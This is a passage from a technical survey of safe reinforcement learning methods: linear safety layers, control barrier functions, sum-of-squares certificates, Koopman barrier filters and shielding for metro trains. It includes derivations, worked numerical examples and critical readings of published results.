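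Liu and colleagues prove that any policy that satisfies the constraints of their extended problem also satisfies the original expected-cost constraint. The proof uses the true expected cost, but the algorithm relies on a learned critic and a random sample of actions. SGPC also applies its corrections only while it updates the actor. During training and in use, the system executes the actor's own action, even when the cost critic predicts that a nearby action would be safer.

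## DDPG with a learned linear safety layer

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) introduced a safety layer that corrects the actor's actions before they reach the system. They tested it with DDPG, but it can be added to any algorithm that outputs continuous actions, including SAC. Their goal was to keep constraints satisfied at all times, including during training, in systems such as data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed limits.

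To correct an action before the system executes it, the layer must predict the action's effect. Dalal and colleagues learned a simple model for this from recorded data, without assuming that the system's equations were known.

### The linear model and its training data

A safety signal c(s) is a measured quantity that must not exceed a limit C. It can be a temperature, or the negative of the distance to a wall. The model predicts the signal one step ahead:

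c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

The vector g(s) has one component for each component of the action, which is the predicted rise in the signal per unit of that action component. The prediction is therefore linear in the action within any one state. A neural network with ten hidden neurons computes g(s) from the state, so the vector can differ from state to state. Each signal, such as the distance to one wall, has its own network.

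Before training DDPG, Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes per task. They started each episode at a random position and took uniformly random actions until the episode reached a time limit or violated a constraint. They then trained each network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and measured c(s′). This requires only single transitions, so a plant's old logs could be used even if the policy that produced them is unknown.

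Variety in the training data mattered more than how closely the model fit it. When the researchers drew one random action per episode and held it throughout, the model predicted more accurately on data collected the same way, but the safety layer built from it performed worse. Training the model further alongside DDPG did not help in their tasks, so they kept it fixed.

The pretraining itself could violate constraints, because a random episode ended only when the object crossed the boundary or time ran out. Dalal and colleagues compare this to a plant where a conservative backup controller takes over before the real limit is reached. Without such a backup, the random episodes would be as dangerous as the early exploration the layer is meant to make safe.

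### The closed-form correction

The layer executes the action closest to the proposal among those that the model predicts to be safe. With μ for the proposed action, it solves

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c(s) + g(s)·a ≤ C.

If μ already satisfies the constraint, the solution is μ. Otherwise the solution lies on the boundary, where the predicted signal equals C. To find it, attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the constraint and form

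½‖a − μ‖² + λ(c + g·a − C).

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = μ − λg. Inserting this into c + g·a = C gives c + g·μ − λ(g·g) = C, and solving for λ yields

λ = max(0, (c + g·μ − C) / (g·g)), a_executed = μ − λg.

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. The maximum with zero covers the case in which the proposal needs no correction.

Suppose the signal is at c = 0.8, the limit is C = 1, g = (0.5, 0), and the actor proposes μ = (1, 0.3). The predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, an excess of 0.3. Since g·g = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, and the executed action is

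(1, 0.3) − 1.2 × (0.5, 0) = (0.4, 0.3).

The predicted signal is now exactly 1. The second component stays at 0.3 because it has no effect on the predicted signal.

With several signals, the layer computes a multiplier for each and applies only the correction with the largest one. This solution is correct if at most one constraint is active, meaning it has a positive multiplier at the optimum. If the example had a second signal with c₂ = 0.9, the same limit of 1 and g₂ = (0, 0.5), its predicted value would be 1.05 and its multiplier 0.2. The layer would apply the correction for the first signal, whose multiplier of 1.2 is larger, and the second signal's predicted value would stay at 1.05, above the limit. Dalal and colleagues argue that an agent avoiding obstacles usually has only one nearest obstacle, and they saw no problems near corners. For systems where limits interact, they suggest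 a numerical solver, a search over the possible combinations of active constraints, or a single model for the smallest of several distances.

"Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces" also describes a more flexible network that takes both state and action as inputs and can represent nonlinear relationships. Finding the nearest safe action then required gradient descent at every step. This worked, but it was slow, needed careful tuning and could stop at a local minimum. With the linear model, the correction takes only a few multiplications. This formula is also differentiable almost everywhere, so a learner can pass gradients through it.

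The correction is only as accurate as g. If the true first component in the example is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the executed action moves the signal to 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.04, which exceeds the limit. The layer left no margin for error because it moved the action exactly to the predicted boundary.

The optimisation problem also omits the actuator's range. If c = 1.15 and g = (0.1, 0), the first action component must fall to −1.5 to bring the signal back to 1. If the actuator is limited to values from −1 to 1, it can only lower the signal to 1.05.

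### Results on four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues built four tasks in which an object must reach a target without leaving a bounded region. The safety layer uses a stricter limit inside the boundary, and the margin is the distance between the two.

| Task | The action sets | Region | Margin | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-1D | Velocity | Interval of length 1 | 0.1 | 30 s |
| Ball-3D | Velocity | Cube with sides of length 1 | 0.1 | 30 s |
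| Spaceship-Corridor | Thrust | Between parallel walls, 1 apart | 0.05 | 15 s |
| Spaceship-Arena | Thrust | Inside four walls in a diamond | 0.05 | 45 s |

The ball earned more reward the closer it was to a target that jumped to a new position every two seconds. The spaceship earned 1,000 points for reaching a fixed target and nothing before that. An episode ended if the ball crossed its boundary or the spaceship's bow touched a wall.

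The researchers compared plain DDPG, DDPG with the layer, and DDPG with reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty near the boundary. The penalty was 1 in the ball tasks and 1,000 in the spaceship tasks. They tested six widths for the penalised zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, and used the best width for each task in the comparison. They trained each method ten times per task. After each training episode they ran an evaluation episode, and they counted how many of these ended in a violation.

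DDPG with the safety layer had no constraint violations in any of the 40 runs. With plain DDPG, many episodes ended in violations. The same was true of DDPG with reward shaping at all six margin widths tested, and no single width worked best across tasks.

The layer also produced the highest returns. Plain DDPG reached a reasonable return in Ball-1D, but only in its better runs in Ball-3D. Reward shaping improved both results, and DDPG with the layer did better still and learned much faster. In the spaceship tasks, DDPG learned a useful policy only with the layer. Returns with reward shaping were strongly negative there, but they must include the shaping penalties, because the task's own reward is never negative.

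Part of the gain in return arises because a crash ends the episode. An untrained spaceship without the layer rarely survives long enough to find the target, its only source of reward, whereas the layer keeps it moving around the region until it meets the target by chance. This advantage would be smaller in a task that gives frequent rewards and does not end after a violation. In recorded episodes from the corridor, the layer corrects actions less often as training proceeds, which suggests that the actor learned to steer away from the walls itself.

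### The margin for inertia

Dalal and colleagues added the margins to give the object room to turn away despite its inertia. In the ball tasks, the action sets the velocity, so a single action can reverse the motion. In the spaceship tasks, the action sets the thrust, which changes the velocity only gradually, so a spaceship moving quickly towards a wall needs several steps to stop.

The vehicle approaching the wall at 10 m/s moves 1 m closer in one step of 0.1 seconds, and full braking reduces this by only 0.025 m. The one-step linear model cannot represent the 1 m, because its predicted change, g(s)·a, is zero whenever a is zero. If the training actions are spread evenly around zero, the best fit captures the 0.025 m effect of braking and leaves the 1 m as error.

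If this layer has a margin of 2 m and the vehicle is 2.1 m from the wall, the layer predicts that a vehicle holding its speed will still be 2.1 m away after the next step, so it approves the action. One step later the vehicle is 1.1 m away, and even under full braking it hits the wall at about 9.4 m/s. A model that included the 1 m travelled during that step would have started braking one step earlier and reduced the impact speed to about 8.9 m/s. The vehicle would still crash because it needs 10 m to stop, which can't be determined from a prediction of the next position alone.

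A large enough margin prevents the collision, but the margin needed grows with the square of the speed. A 2 m margin covers the stopping distance only up to about 4.5 m/s. A 10 m margin covers it up to 10 m/s, but also keeps a slow vehicle 10 m from the wall when it could safely go closer. Dalal and colleagues chose a fixed margin by hand for each task, and it was enough at the speeds their damped spaceship reached. They limit their claim to systems in which adjusting one or a few actions can restore safety.

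### Zero violations without a proof

Dalal and colleagues prove that their formula solves the correction problem if a solution exists and at most one constraint is active. The proof applies only to the signal the model predicts. Guaranteeing the real signal would require a bound on the model's error in every state the system can reach and for every action the layer may choose. For instance, if the error never exceeded 0.05, limiting the predicted signal to 0.95 would keep the real signal at or below 1 for one step. The average squared error on random episodes does not bound the worst-case error.

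Even with that bound, the layer would be a valid module only if its actions kept the system inside an invariant safe set, and the pretraining does not identify one.

The evidence for safety is therefore the test record. Ten training runs per task had no violations, which shows with 95% confidence only that the probability of a violation in a new run is below about 26%. The risk per episode is much lower, because each run has many episodes. The published counts come from the evaluation episodes, though Dalal and colleagues also state that the layer prevented violations throughout training. The result applies to four simulated tasks with simple dynamics, and the model learned from the same simulator used to test it.

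### Three agents and infeasible corrections

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) applied the layer to three agents that must steer towards separate targets in a plane without colliding. They trained the agents with MADDPG, a version of DDPG with a separate actor for each agent and critics that receive the states and actions of all agents. One central layer corrected all three actions together.

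Here the assumption of a single active constraint fails. If agent A is about to hit agent B, then B is also about to hit A, and each has its own constraint. The researchers therefore replaced the closed form with a numerical solver. They also dropped the assumption that a safe correction always exists, and compared two versions of the layer. The hard version enforces every predicted limit and leaves the actions uncorrected when the solver finds no solution. The soft version permits an excess εⱼ ≥ 0 over each limit at a high price:

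minimise ‖a − μ‖² + ρ(ε₁ + ε₂ + …) subject to cⱼ + gⱼ·a ≤ Cⱼ + εⱼ for every j.

If ρ is large enough, the soft version returns the same action as the hard one whenever a safe correction exists. When none exists, it still returns an action with a small predicted excess over the limit. The experiments used ρ = 1,000.

Under normal conditions, neither version had a collision during training or testing. In two more difficult tests, the agents either started in unsafe positions or were subject to a random disturbance after each step. The hard version encountered infeasible corrections in 20.9% of episodes with unsafe starts and 56.7% of episodes with disturbances. The table gives the average number of collisions over ten runs.

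| Condition | Phase | No layer | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe start | Training, 8,000 episodes | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Unsafe start | Test, 100 episodes | 1,387 | 137 | 53 |
| Disturbance | Training, 8,000 episodes | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |
| Disturbance | Test, 100 episodes | 1,500 | 678 | 41 |

The soft version removed about 98% of the training collisions. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues describe the remaining violations as very rare, but the averages still come to about one collision every two episodes. Some may have been unavoidable after an unsafe start. In training, the algorithm also adds exploration noise after the correction, so the executed actions differ slightly from those the layer computed.

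With disturbances, the layer had no clear effect on reward. With unsafe starts, the soft version's average reward was −136, compared with −94 without a layer, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

### Later tests on other systems

The closest later test for off-policy learning is in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who combined the layer with TD3 on six tasks and trained each combination five times. The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation, first in tests of the trained policy and then over all of training.

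| Task | Test, TD3 | Test, with layer | Training, TD3 | Training, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 62.6 | 8.0 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12.9 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| Point robot among hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 5.8 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

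The layer lowered the test rate on every task, though hardly at all for the point robot, and the rate never came close to zero. The Lagrangian version of TD3 had lower test rates than the layer on four of the six tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the layer's weak results to errors in the linear model and to a correction that accounts for only the next step. In their tests, choosing an action took 0.8 milliseconds with the layer and 0.5 without it.

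The researchers' choice of signal put the layer at a disadvantage. Every algorithm received a cost of 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, because the researchers wanted to avoid hand-designed signals for each task. For the vehicle 11 m from the wall, the next cost is 0 whatever the action, so an accurate model has g = 0 and the layer changes nothing. The cost begins to depend on the action only just before impact, when it is too late to brake. The distances used in 2018 change gradually and give earlier warning. The model was also trained differently. According to *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a paper on the software used in these tests, the toolkit trains the linear model together with the policy, because a changing policy visits states that older data do not cover.

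Tests with on-policy algorithms suggest that the layer works best on simple systems. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) added a pretrained layer to PPO. On a cart with a pole, it eventually satisfied the constraints about as well as controllers that start from an approximate physical model, but it needed far more data. On a quadrotor whose prescribed path ran outside the permitted region, it reduced violations but did not eliminate them. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combined the layer with TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy. In navigation tasks with eight hazards, the layer kept violations low for a drone and a three-joint arm. On a four-legged robot with eight motor torques, the linear approximation became less accurate and violations rose sharply.

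Zhao, He and Liu (2021), in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, found that the layer failed to reduce PPO's violations in Safety Gym. They too blame the linear model, but they consider the choice of signal more important. In one unsafe state, they computed the effect of every combination of the robot's two controls. None increased the robot's distance from the obstacle at the next step, so the layer could not have found a safe action even with an exact model. When they changed the signal to include how fast the robot was approaching the obstacle, some of the same combinations improved it, and more did so as they gave speed more weight.

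## DDPG and SAC with control barrier functions

Zhao and colleagues' change of signal helped because the distance to an obstacle does not by itself show whether a safe action will exist at the next step. A control barrier function is a safety signal for which one always does. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative on an invariant safe set and negative outside it. From every state s in the set, at least one available action must lead to a next state s′ with

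h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s).

The constant η lies between 0 and 1 and limits the fraction of its value that h may lose in one step. The safety module allows only actions that satisfy this condition.

### The safety proof and the quadratic program

The proof is by induction, as for any valid module. If the system starts in a state s₀ with h(s₀) ≥ 0, a permitted action gives h(s₁) ≥ (1 − η)h(s₀) ≥ 0, and the same holds at every later step. The system therefore never leaves the set if the module predicts h(s′) correctly.

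*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the continuous-time version. The rate of change of h must be at least −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, this is Nagumo's condition that h must not fall. Further inside, h may fall, so the system can approach the boundary gradually. Some earlier methods didn't allow h to fall anywhere, which is stricter than safety requires. The condition also moves the system back towards the set after a disturbance. For example, if a push lowers h to −1, then in discrete time with η = 0.1, h must rise to at least −0.9 at the next step.

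To choose among the permitted actions, the module solves

minimise ½‖a − a_proposed‖² subject to h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s) and a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max.

If h(s′) depends linearly on the action, this problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve at every control step. In continuous time, the constraint is linear in the action for any smooth h if the action enters the system's equations linearly. In discrete time, the problem is generally nonlinear and harder to solve, as *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* (Agrawal and Sreenath, 2017) points out.

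For example, a robot's action is its speed v towards a wall 2 m away. The time step is 0.1 s, η is 0.1, and h is the distance d to the wall. After one step the distance is 2 − 0.1v, and the condition requires it to be at least 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 m, so the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s. If the actor proposes 5 m/s, the program returns 2 m/s. At a distance of 1 m the limit is 1 m/s, so the robot slows as it approaches and never reaches the wall. With η = 1, the condition reduces to h(s′) ≥ 0, the rule of the linear safety layer, and the robot could drive at 20 m/s and reach the wall in one step.

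### Subtracting the braking distance

Distance alone fails as a barrier function when the action is an acceleration. Suppose the vehicle with maximum braking of 5 m/s² is now 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, again with h = d and η = 0.1. If it holds its speed, it will be 9 m away after one step. The condition requires at least 9 m, so the program allows this. The following step must then leave at least 8.1 m, but even full braking leaves only 8.025 m. The program has no solution, and the vehicle will hit the wall because it needs 10 m to stop and has only 9 m.

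Distance is not a control barrier function for this vehicle, because some states with d ≥ 0 have no permitted action. In continuous time, the rate of change of d is −v, which does not contain the acceleration. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) notes that in such cases the condition permits either every action or none.

Subtracting the braking distance solves the problem:

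h(s) = d − v²/(2b),

where b is the maximum braking. For this vehicle h = d − v²/10, so h ≥ 0 describes the invariant safe set found earlier, and full braking is a permitted action in every state of it.

At 10 m/s, holding the speed lowers h by 1 m per step. With η = 0.1, the program allows this only while h is at least 10 m, so it begins to intervene 20 m from the wall. With η = 1, it begins to intervene at 11 m. A smaller η makes the module intervene earlier but does not enlarge the safe set.

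*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* uses the same subtraction to keep a car in its lane. Here h is the distance to the edge of the permitted strip minus the distance the car needs to stop its sideways motion. The paper also simulates cruise control behind a slower car, with a required gap of 1.8 seconds. A barrier function without force limits kept the gap but required harder braking than the intended maximum of 0.25 g. With a barrier function that included the distance lost during limited braking, the car braked earlier and met both requirements. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) describes the same correction to the simple time-gap barrier.

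### DDPG with a partly known model

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combined a barrier function with DDPG and with the on-policy algorithm TRPO. They describe the system as

s′ = f(s) + g(s)a + w(s).

A rough model supplies f and g, and the algorithm learns the remaining part, w, from recorded transitions. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate μ(s) for each state and a standard deviation σ(s), which is small near the data and larger far from them. The algorithm refits the process after each episode, using only the latest 1,000 or so transitions.

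The barrier function must be linear, h(s) = p·s + q, so that the optimization remains a quadratic program. For the vehicle, this rules out the term v²/10. At speeds up to 10 m/s, a designer could use h = d − 2v instead, since braking at 5 m/s² can keep it non-negative. This function requires a distance of 20 m at 10 m/s, twice the actual stopping distance.

The program looks for the smallest correction that satisfies

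p·(f(s) + g(s)a + μ(s)) + q − k|p|·σ(s) ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε,

where |p| contains the absolute values of the components of p. The term with σ is a margin for model error, and k sets its width. With k = 2, the true value of w(s) lies within the margin with a probability of about 95%. The slack ε ≥ 0 relaxes the condition when no action can meet it, at a price of, for example, 10¹² per unit. A further network learns to reproduce earlier corrections and adds its output to the actor's, but the program checks the combined action, so errors in that network do not affect the guarantee.

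Cheng and colleagues prove that the system stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ if the program has a solution with ε = 0 in every state of the set and the Gaussian process bounds the error in w with probability 1 − δ.

One test used a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The rough model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. Plain DDPG and TRPO left the permitted range by a wide margin during training, while the versions with the barrier never left it and came close to the best possible reward much sooner. At first, the program held the pendulum near the edge of the range, but by the end of training it no longer had to correct the actor.

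This test does not quite match the theorem, which assumes that the unknown part w(s) depends only on the state. The wrong mass and length also change the effect of the torque. By the paper's equations, the true effect is about 2.7 times the modelled one, so the model error grows with the torque.

The other test simulated five cars in a line. The algorithm controlled the fourth car's acceleration, using a model that ignored drag and predicted the neighbouring drivers' behaviour inaccurately. The barrier required a gap of at least 2 m. No trial with the barrier violated this limit, while almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. DDPG failed to learn a good policy in either case, but the barrier still kept it safe.

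### DDPG with sum-of-squares programming

A polynomial h can include the braking term v²/10, which a linear h can't. *Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control* (Huang, Li and Han, 2022) extended Cheng and colleagues' design to polynomial barrier functions. It uses sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, 2x² + 2x + 1 equals x² + (x + 1)², so it is never negative.

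The method first approximates the system's equations by polynomials, with a Gaussian process for the unknown part. It then searches for a small correction to DDPG's action, such that

h(s′) − h(s) − L(s)h(s)

is a sum of squares, where L(s) is also a sum of squares. Wherever h(s) ≥ 0, the product L(s)h(s) is non-negative, so h(s′) must be at least h(s). A solution therefore covers every state in the safe set, whereas the quadratic program checks only the present state. Further conditions concern individual unsafe regions. The designer supplies h, and the program computes the correction.

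With η = 0, h can never fall, so the robot 2 m from the wall could not move any closer to it. This is less restrictive for a pendulum that should stand upright, because moving towards upright both raises the safety margin and serves the task.

In the pendulum test, again with a 1-radian limit and a 40% error in mass and length, each algorithm trained for 150 episodes of 200 steps. Plain DDPG left the permitted range. Huang and colleagues' version stayed inside it, reached lower angular speeds and stabilised the pendulum faster, but it needed more computing time. Cheng and colleagues had reported no violations with their own method on a very similar task, but in Huang and colleagues' rerun of it the pendulum sometimes left the permitted range, so the absence of violations in one implementation is weak evidence that another will avoid them.

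The guarantee assumes that the sum-of-squares program has a solution and that the polynomial model describes the real system with probability at least (1 − δ)^k, where k is the number of measurements. With δ = 0.01, this lower bound is 37% for 100 measurements and about 0.004% for 1,000, so collecting more data weakens the guarantee. The program also uses only the Gaussian process's mean estimate, without a margin for uncertainty, so even a small model error can make the actual h negative when its predicted value is 0.

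### SAC with a learned linear model

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, learn the whole model from data and combine the barrier with SAC. Their method follows an idea from Koopman operator theory: a nonlinear system can behave almost linearly when described by a longer list of quantities. They extend the state to a vector z that contains the original state and 32 nonlinear functions of it. From 10,000 transitions under random actions, they fit matrices A and B so that

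z′ ≈ Az + Ba.

If h(z) = c·z + e for a fixed vector c and a fixed number e, the barrier condition is linear in the action, so the optimization remains a quadratic program.

To allow for model error, Kushwaha and Biron measure r = z′ − Az − Ba on 2,000 further transitions. Only its component c·r affects h. They set a margin ρ at the 95th percentile of |c·r| and require

h(Az + Ba) ≥ (1 − η)h(z) + ρ.

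If the true error is at most ρ, it lowers h by no more than the margin, so h(z′) ≥ (1 − η)h(z) and the induction works as before. The theorem assumes that the error stays within ρ at every step, that the program always has a solution without slack, and that h ≥ 0 implies physical safety.

The experiments used η = 0.9 and three training runs per method. Each cell in the last three columns gives the result for plain SAC, then for SAC with the barrier.

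| Task | Margin ρ | Violations, % of steps | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole, balancing | 0.0009 | 23.0 / 0.0 | 9.6 / 9.6 | 88.5 / 88.6 |
| Cart with pole, tracking | 0.0009 | 35.0 / 0.0 | 28.4 / 23.9 | 95.6 / 97.0 |
| Quadrotor, balancing | 0.0013 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 1.6 / 1.3 | 196.0 / 195.5 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 12.5 / 0.4 | 31.4 / 32.3 | 195.8 / 170.6 |
| Walker with speed limit | 0.698 | 77.8 / 37.0 | 778 / 66 | 3,803 / 2,607 |
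| HalfCheetah with speed limit | 1.782 | 97.9 / 82.8 | 979 / 191 | 7,741 / 2,290 |

Kushwaha and Biron conclude that the barrier works when ρ is small. On the walker, the Lagrangian version of SAC had violations at only 3.3% of steps and a slightly higher return than the barrier version. They attribute the barrier version's weaker result to its linear model, which cannot capture the sudden changes in speed when a foot hits the ground.

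The violation rates and costs in the table are inconsistent. On the cart-balancing task, the barrier reduces violations from 23% to zero without changing the cost. On quadrotor tracking, it removes nearly all violations, yet the cost rises slightly. For plain SAC on the walker and HalfCheetah, the violation rate equals the cost divided by 1,000. Dividing the barrier version's costs by 1,000 gives 6.6% and 19.1%, far below its published violation rates.

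The cart results have another inconsistency. The cart must stay within 0.2 m of the centre, so the smaller of its two barrier values, 0.2 − x and 0.2 + x, can never exceed 0.2. Kushwaha and Biron report a minimum of about 1.94 for balancing. The module may have enforced a limit of about 2 m instead of 0.2 m. The zero violations are therefore doubtful evidence that the barrier kept the cart within its stated limit. They also come from tests after training. During training, h for the cart was not positive at the start and became positive within the first 20,000 steps, so the published results do not show safety from the start.

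The quadrotor's barrier shows how to handle an action that affects acceleration. Thrust has almost no effect on altitude y within one step, so Kushwaha and Biron used

h = k₁(y − y_min) + k₂ẏ,

where ẏ is the vertical speed and k₁ and k₂ are positive. While h ≥ 0, the quadrotor can't descend faster than (k₁/k₂)(y − y_min), so it slows down as it nears the minimum altitude. This change increased the action's effect on h about 40-fold. For the cart, whose action is a force, they used position alone, which has the same defect as using only distance for the vehicle.

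### Who supplies h

The designer supplies h in all three systems. Cheng and colleagues call having a valid safe set a significant assumption, because such sets are hard to compute. If the set is not invariant, the program will have no solution in some of the set's states.

Ames and colleagues construct h from an evasive manoeuvre such as full braking. For each state, the designer computes how the system would move under that manoeuvre and sets h to the smallest safety margin along the way. For the vehicle, that margin is the distance left when it stops, d − v²/10. The manoeuvre need not be safe from every state, because h is negative wherever it fails, which puts those states outside the safe set. A poor manoeuvre therefore gives a smaller safe set, but the guarantee still holds if the model is correct and h is smooth enough.

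Where that margin has no simple formula, the designer can compute it by simulating the manoeuvre. But the quadratic program also requires the gradient of h, and computing that numerically takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables.

Sum-of-squares programming can also search for h. Ames and colleagues require h to be negative wherever the system violates its limits, and the evasive manoeuvre to satisfy the barrier condition wherever h ≥ 0. Searching for h and the multipliers in the proof together is difficult because these unknowns are multiplied by each other. A common method alternates between them, improving one while holding the other fixed. It can find a valid h for systems with polynomial equations, though often one with a smaller safe set than necessary. Another approach, covered later, learns a value function that approximates the largest safe set.

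### When the program has no solution

Even with a correct physical limit, the program may have no solution because the actuators are too weak or the margin for error is too large. Both Cheng et al. and Kushwaha and Biron add slack so that the program still returns an action, but an action that needs slack does not satisfy the original condition.

Cheng and colleagues calculate the cost of bounded slack. If the system only achieves h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε, adding ε/η to both sides gives

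h(s′) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)(h(s) + ε/η).

This is the barrier condition for h + ε/η, so the system stays in the larger set h ≥ −ε/η. With η = 0.1 and a slack of up to 1 cm per step, a robot could pass its limit by 10 cm. The designer can compensate by moving the limit 10 cm inwards, but this requires a bound on ε that holds throughout the larger set.

The walker's margin shows how a safeguard can make the program infeasible. Suppose the walker is 0.5 m/s below its speed limit, so h = 0.5. With η = 0.9 and ρ = 0.698, the predicted h after one step must be at least 0.05 + 0.698 = 0.748. The walker must slow down by about 0.25 m/s in one step, even though it already obeys the limit.

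By Kushwaha and Biron's formula, the condition becomes harder to satisfy as h becomes more negative, although they argue that it becomes trivial once h is sufficiently negative. At the lowest reported value for the walker, h = −7.81, the next prediction must be at least −0.781 + 0.698 = −0.083. The walker would have to lose almost all its excess speed in one step. The program is then infeasible, and the slack makes up the difference.

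A smaller η made the conflict worse. With η = 0.7, the module changed the action at 85% of steps and the mean return fell to about 26. The walker's violation rate was only 6.7%, mostly because it had not learned to walk. With η = 0.5, the program was usually infeasible, the return was 3,405 and the violation rate was 84.5%. The figures for each setting come from a single training run, so their exact values are uncertain.

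### Error bounds outside the data

If the bound on model error is known, the module can ensure safety by subtracting it from the predicted h. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies how these functions behave when the system differs from its model. The systems for DDPG and SAC estimate their error bounds from data, so their designers must also show that the bounds hold in new states and over many steps.

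A percentile can give a guarantee for a single step. Kushwaha and Biron use conformal prediction, which compares a new error with a ranked list of earlier ones. If the new error comes from the same distribution as the 2,000 measured errors, a margin equal to a suitably chosen error from the list covers it with probability at least 95%. In an episode of 1,000 steps, however, about 50 errors may exceed the margin. Many will do no harm, because h is well above zero or the error raises h, but the theorem no longer applies to the whole episode.

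A guarantee for the whole episode needs a much stricter margin. With two barrier functions, 1,000 steps and a permitted total failure probability of 2%, each check's failure probability can be at most 0.02/2,000 = 0.00001. Using the largest of 2,000 measured errors as the margin would not guarantee this, so the method returns an infinite margin. No action can then satisfy the constraint, h ≥ ∞, although Kushwaha and Biron write that it becomes trivial. A finite margin requires about 100,000 measurements.

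Cheng and colleagues' margin has a similar gap. The 95% probability at k = 2 applies to the error in one state, while their theorem requires the bound to hold in every state the system visits. If the errors in 200 steps were independent, the probability that all 200 stayed within their bounds would be less than 0.01%. The real figure is probably higher because errors in neighbouring states are usually similar, but Cheng and colleagues do not calculate it in their proof.

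Learning also changes the distribution of states. Kushwaha and Biron measure the errors before training, under a data-collection policy, and acknowledge that SAC's changing policy generally violates their assumption that the distribution stays the same. A Gaussian process handles unfamiliar states better because its margin grows away from the data, whereas ρ is the same everywhere. But how much the margin grows depends on an assumption about how similar states are to each other, which a sudden contact force can violate.

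Kushwaha and Biron recommend comparing the actual errors with ρ during training. This can reveal that the margin is too small, but only after an error larger than ρ has occurred. Problems can also appear late in training. In their walker tests, all three values of η seemed safe after 150,000 steps because the robot had not yet learned to move fast, and the differences appeared only once it reached higher speeds.

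## DDPG and SAC with a shield and tree search in train control

A control barrier function limits a physical quantity such as speed or distance, but some safety rules also concern the order of actions. For example, a train may have to coast between traction and braking, so whether it can brake depends on its previous action as well as its speed. A shield can enforce both kinds of rule. In this section, "shield" has a narrower meaning than in the introduction and refers to a safety module that a program computes in advance from a formal rule and a finite model of the system.

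Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed shielding for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, Zhao (2023) combined a shield and two other components with DDPG and SAC to drive simulated metro trains. Zhao's reason was that no traditional off-policy algorithm, including these two, guarantees safety. On a real metro, a separate protection system slows a train that goes too fast, and Zhao wants a controller that rarely triggers it.

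Earlier work on trains mostly handled speeding in simpler ways. Of the eleven studies that Zhao lists, four subtract a penalty from the reward. Zhao objects that a designer must run several simulations to learn the effect of a penalty weight, which is no use on a real line. Another common method resets the speed to the limit whenever the train exceeds it. The agent's action then no longer determines what happens next, and the correction ignores long-term reward.

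### The rule as an automaton

Zhao's worked example has a single speed limit of 120 km/h and three actions: traction, coasting and braking. The speed must stay between 1 and 119 km/h, and the train must coast between traction and braking, in either order. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, can express this as

G(speed > 1) ∧ G(speed < 119) ∧ G(traction → X ¬braking) ∧ G(braking → X ¬traction).

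G means "at every step", X "at the next step", ∧ "and", ¬ "not", and the arrow "if … then".

Zhao also uses the operator U ("until") in the last two conditions, but the result does not match the intended rule. The first is "traction → X(coasting) U braking". If X covers the whole phrase, braking may follow traction immediately, because "coasting until braking" is also true when braking starts at once. If X covers only coasting, as the usual order of operations requires, no sequence that contains a traction step can satisfy the condition. A shield enforces the formula as written, so its designer has to check the formula as carefully as the model. The lower speed limit would also prevent the train from stopping at a station, so the example covers only the middle of a journey.

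The rule is a safety specification, which means that any violation can be detected after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. "The train eventually arrives" is not one, because however late the train is, it could still arrive.

A program can translate any safety specification in this logic into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the observation and the action at each step. For the train, the automaton has to store only the last action, so it needs one state each for traction, coasting and braking, plus an error state. It enters the error state if the train brakes in the traction state or exceeds 119 km/h in any state.

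### The safety game

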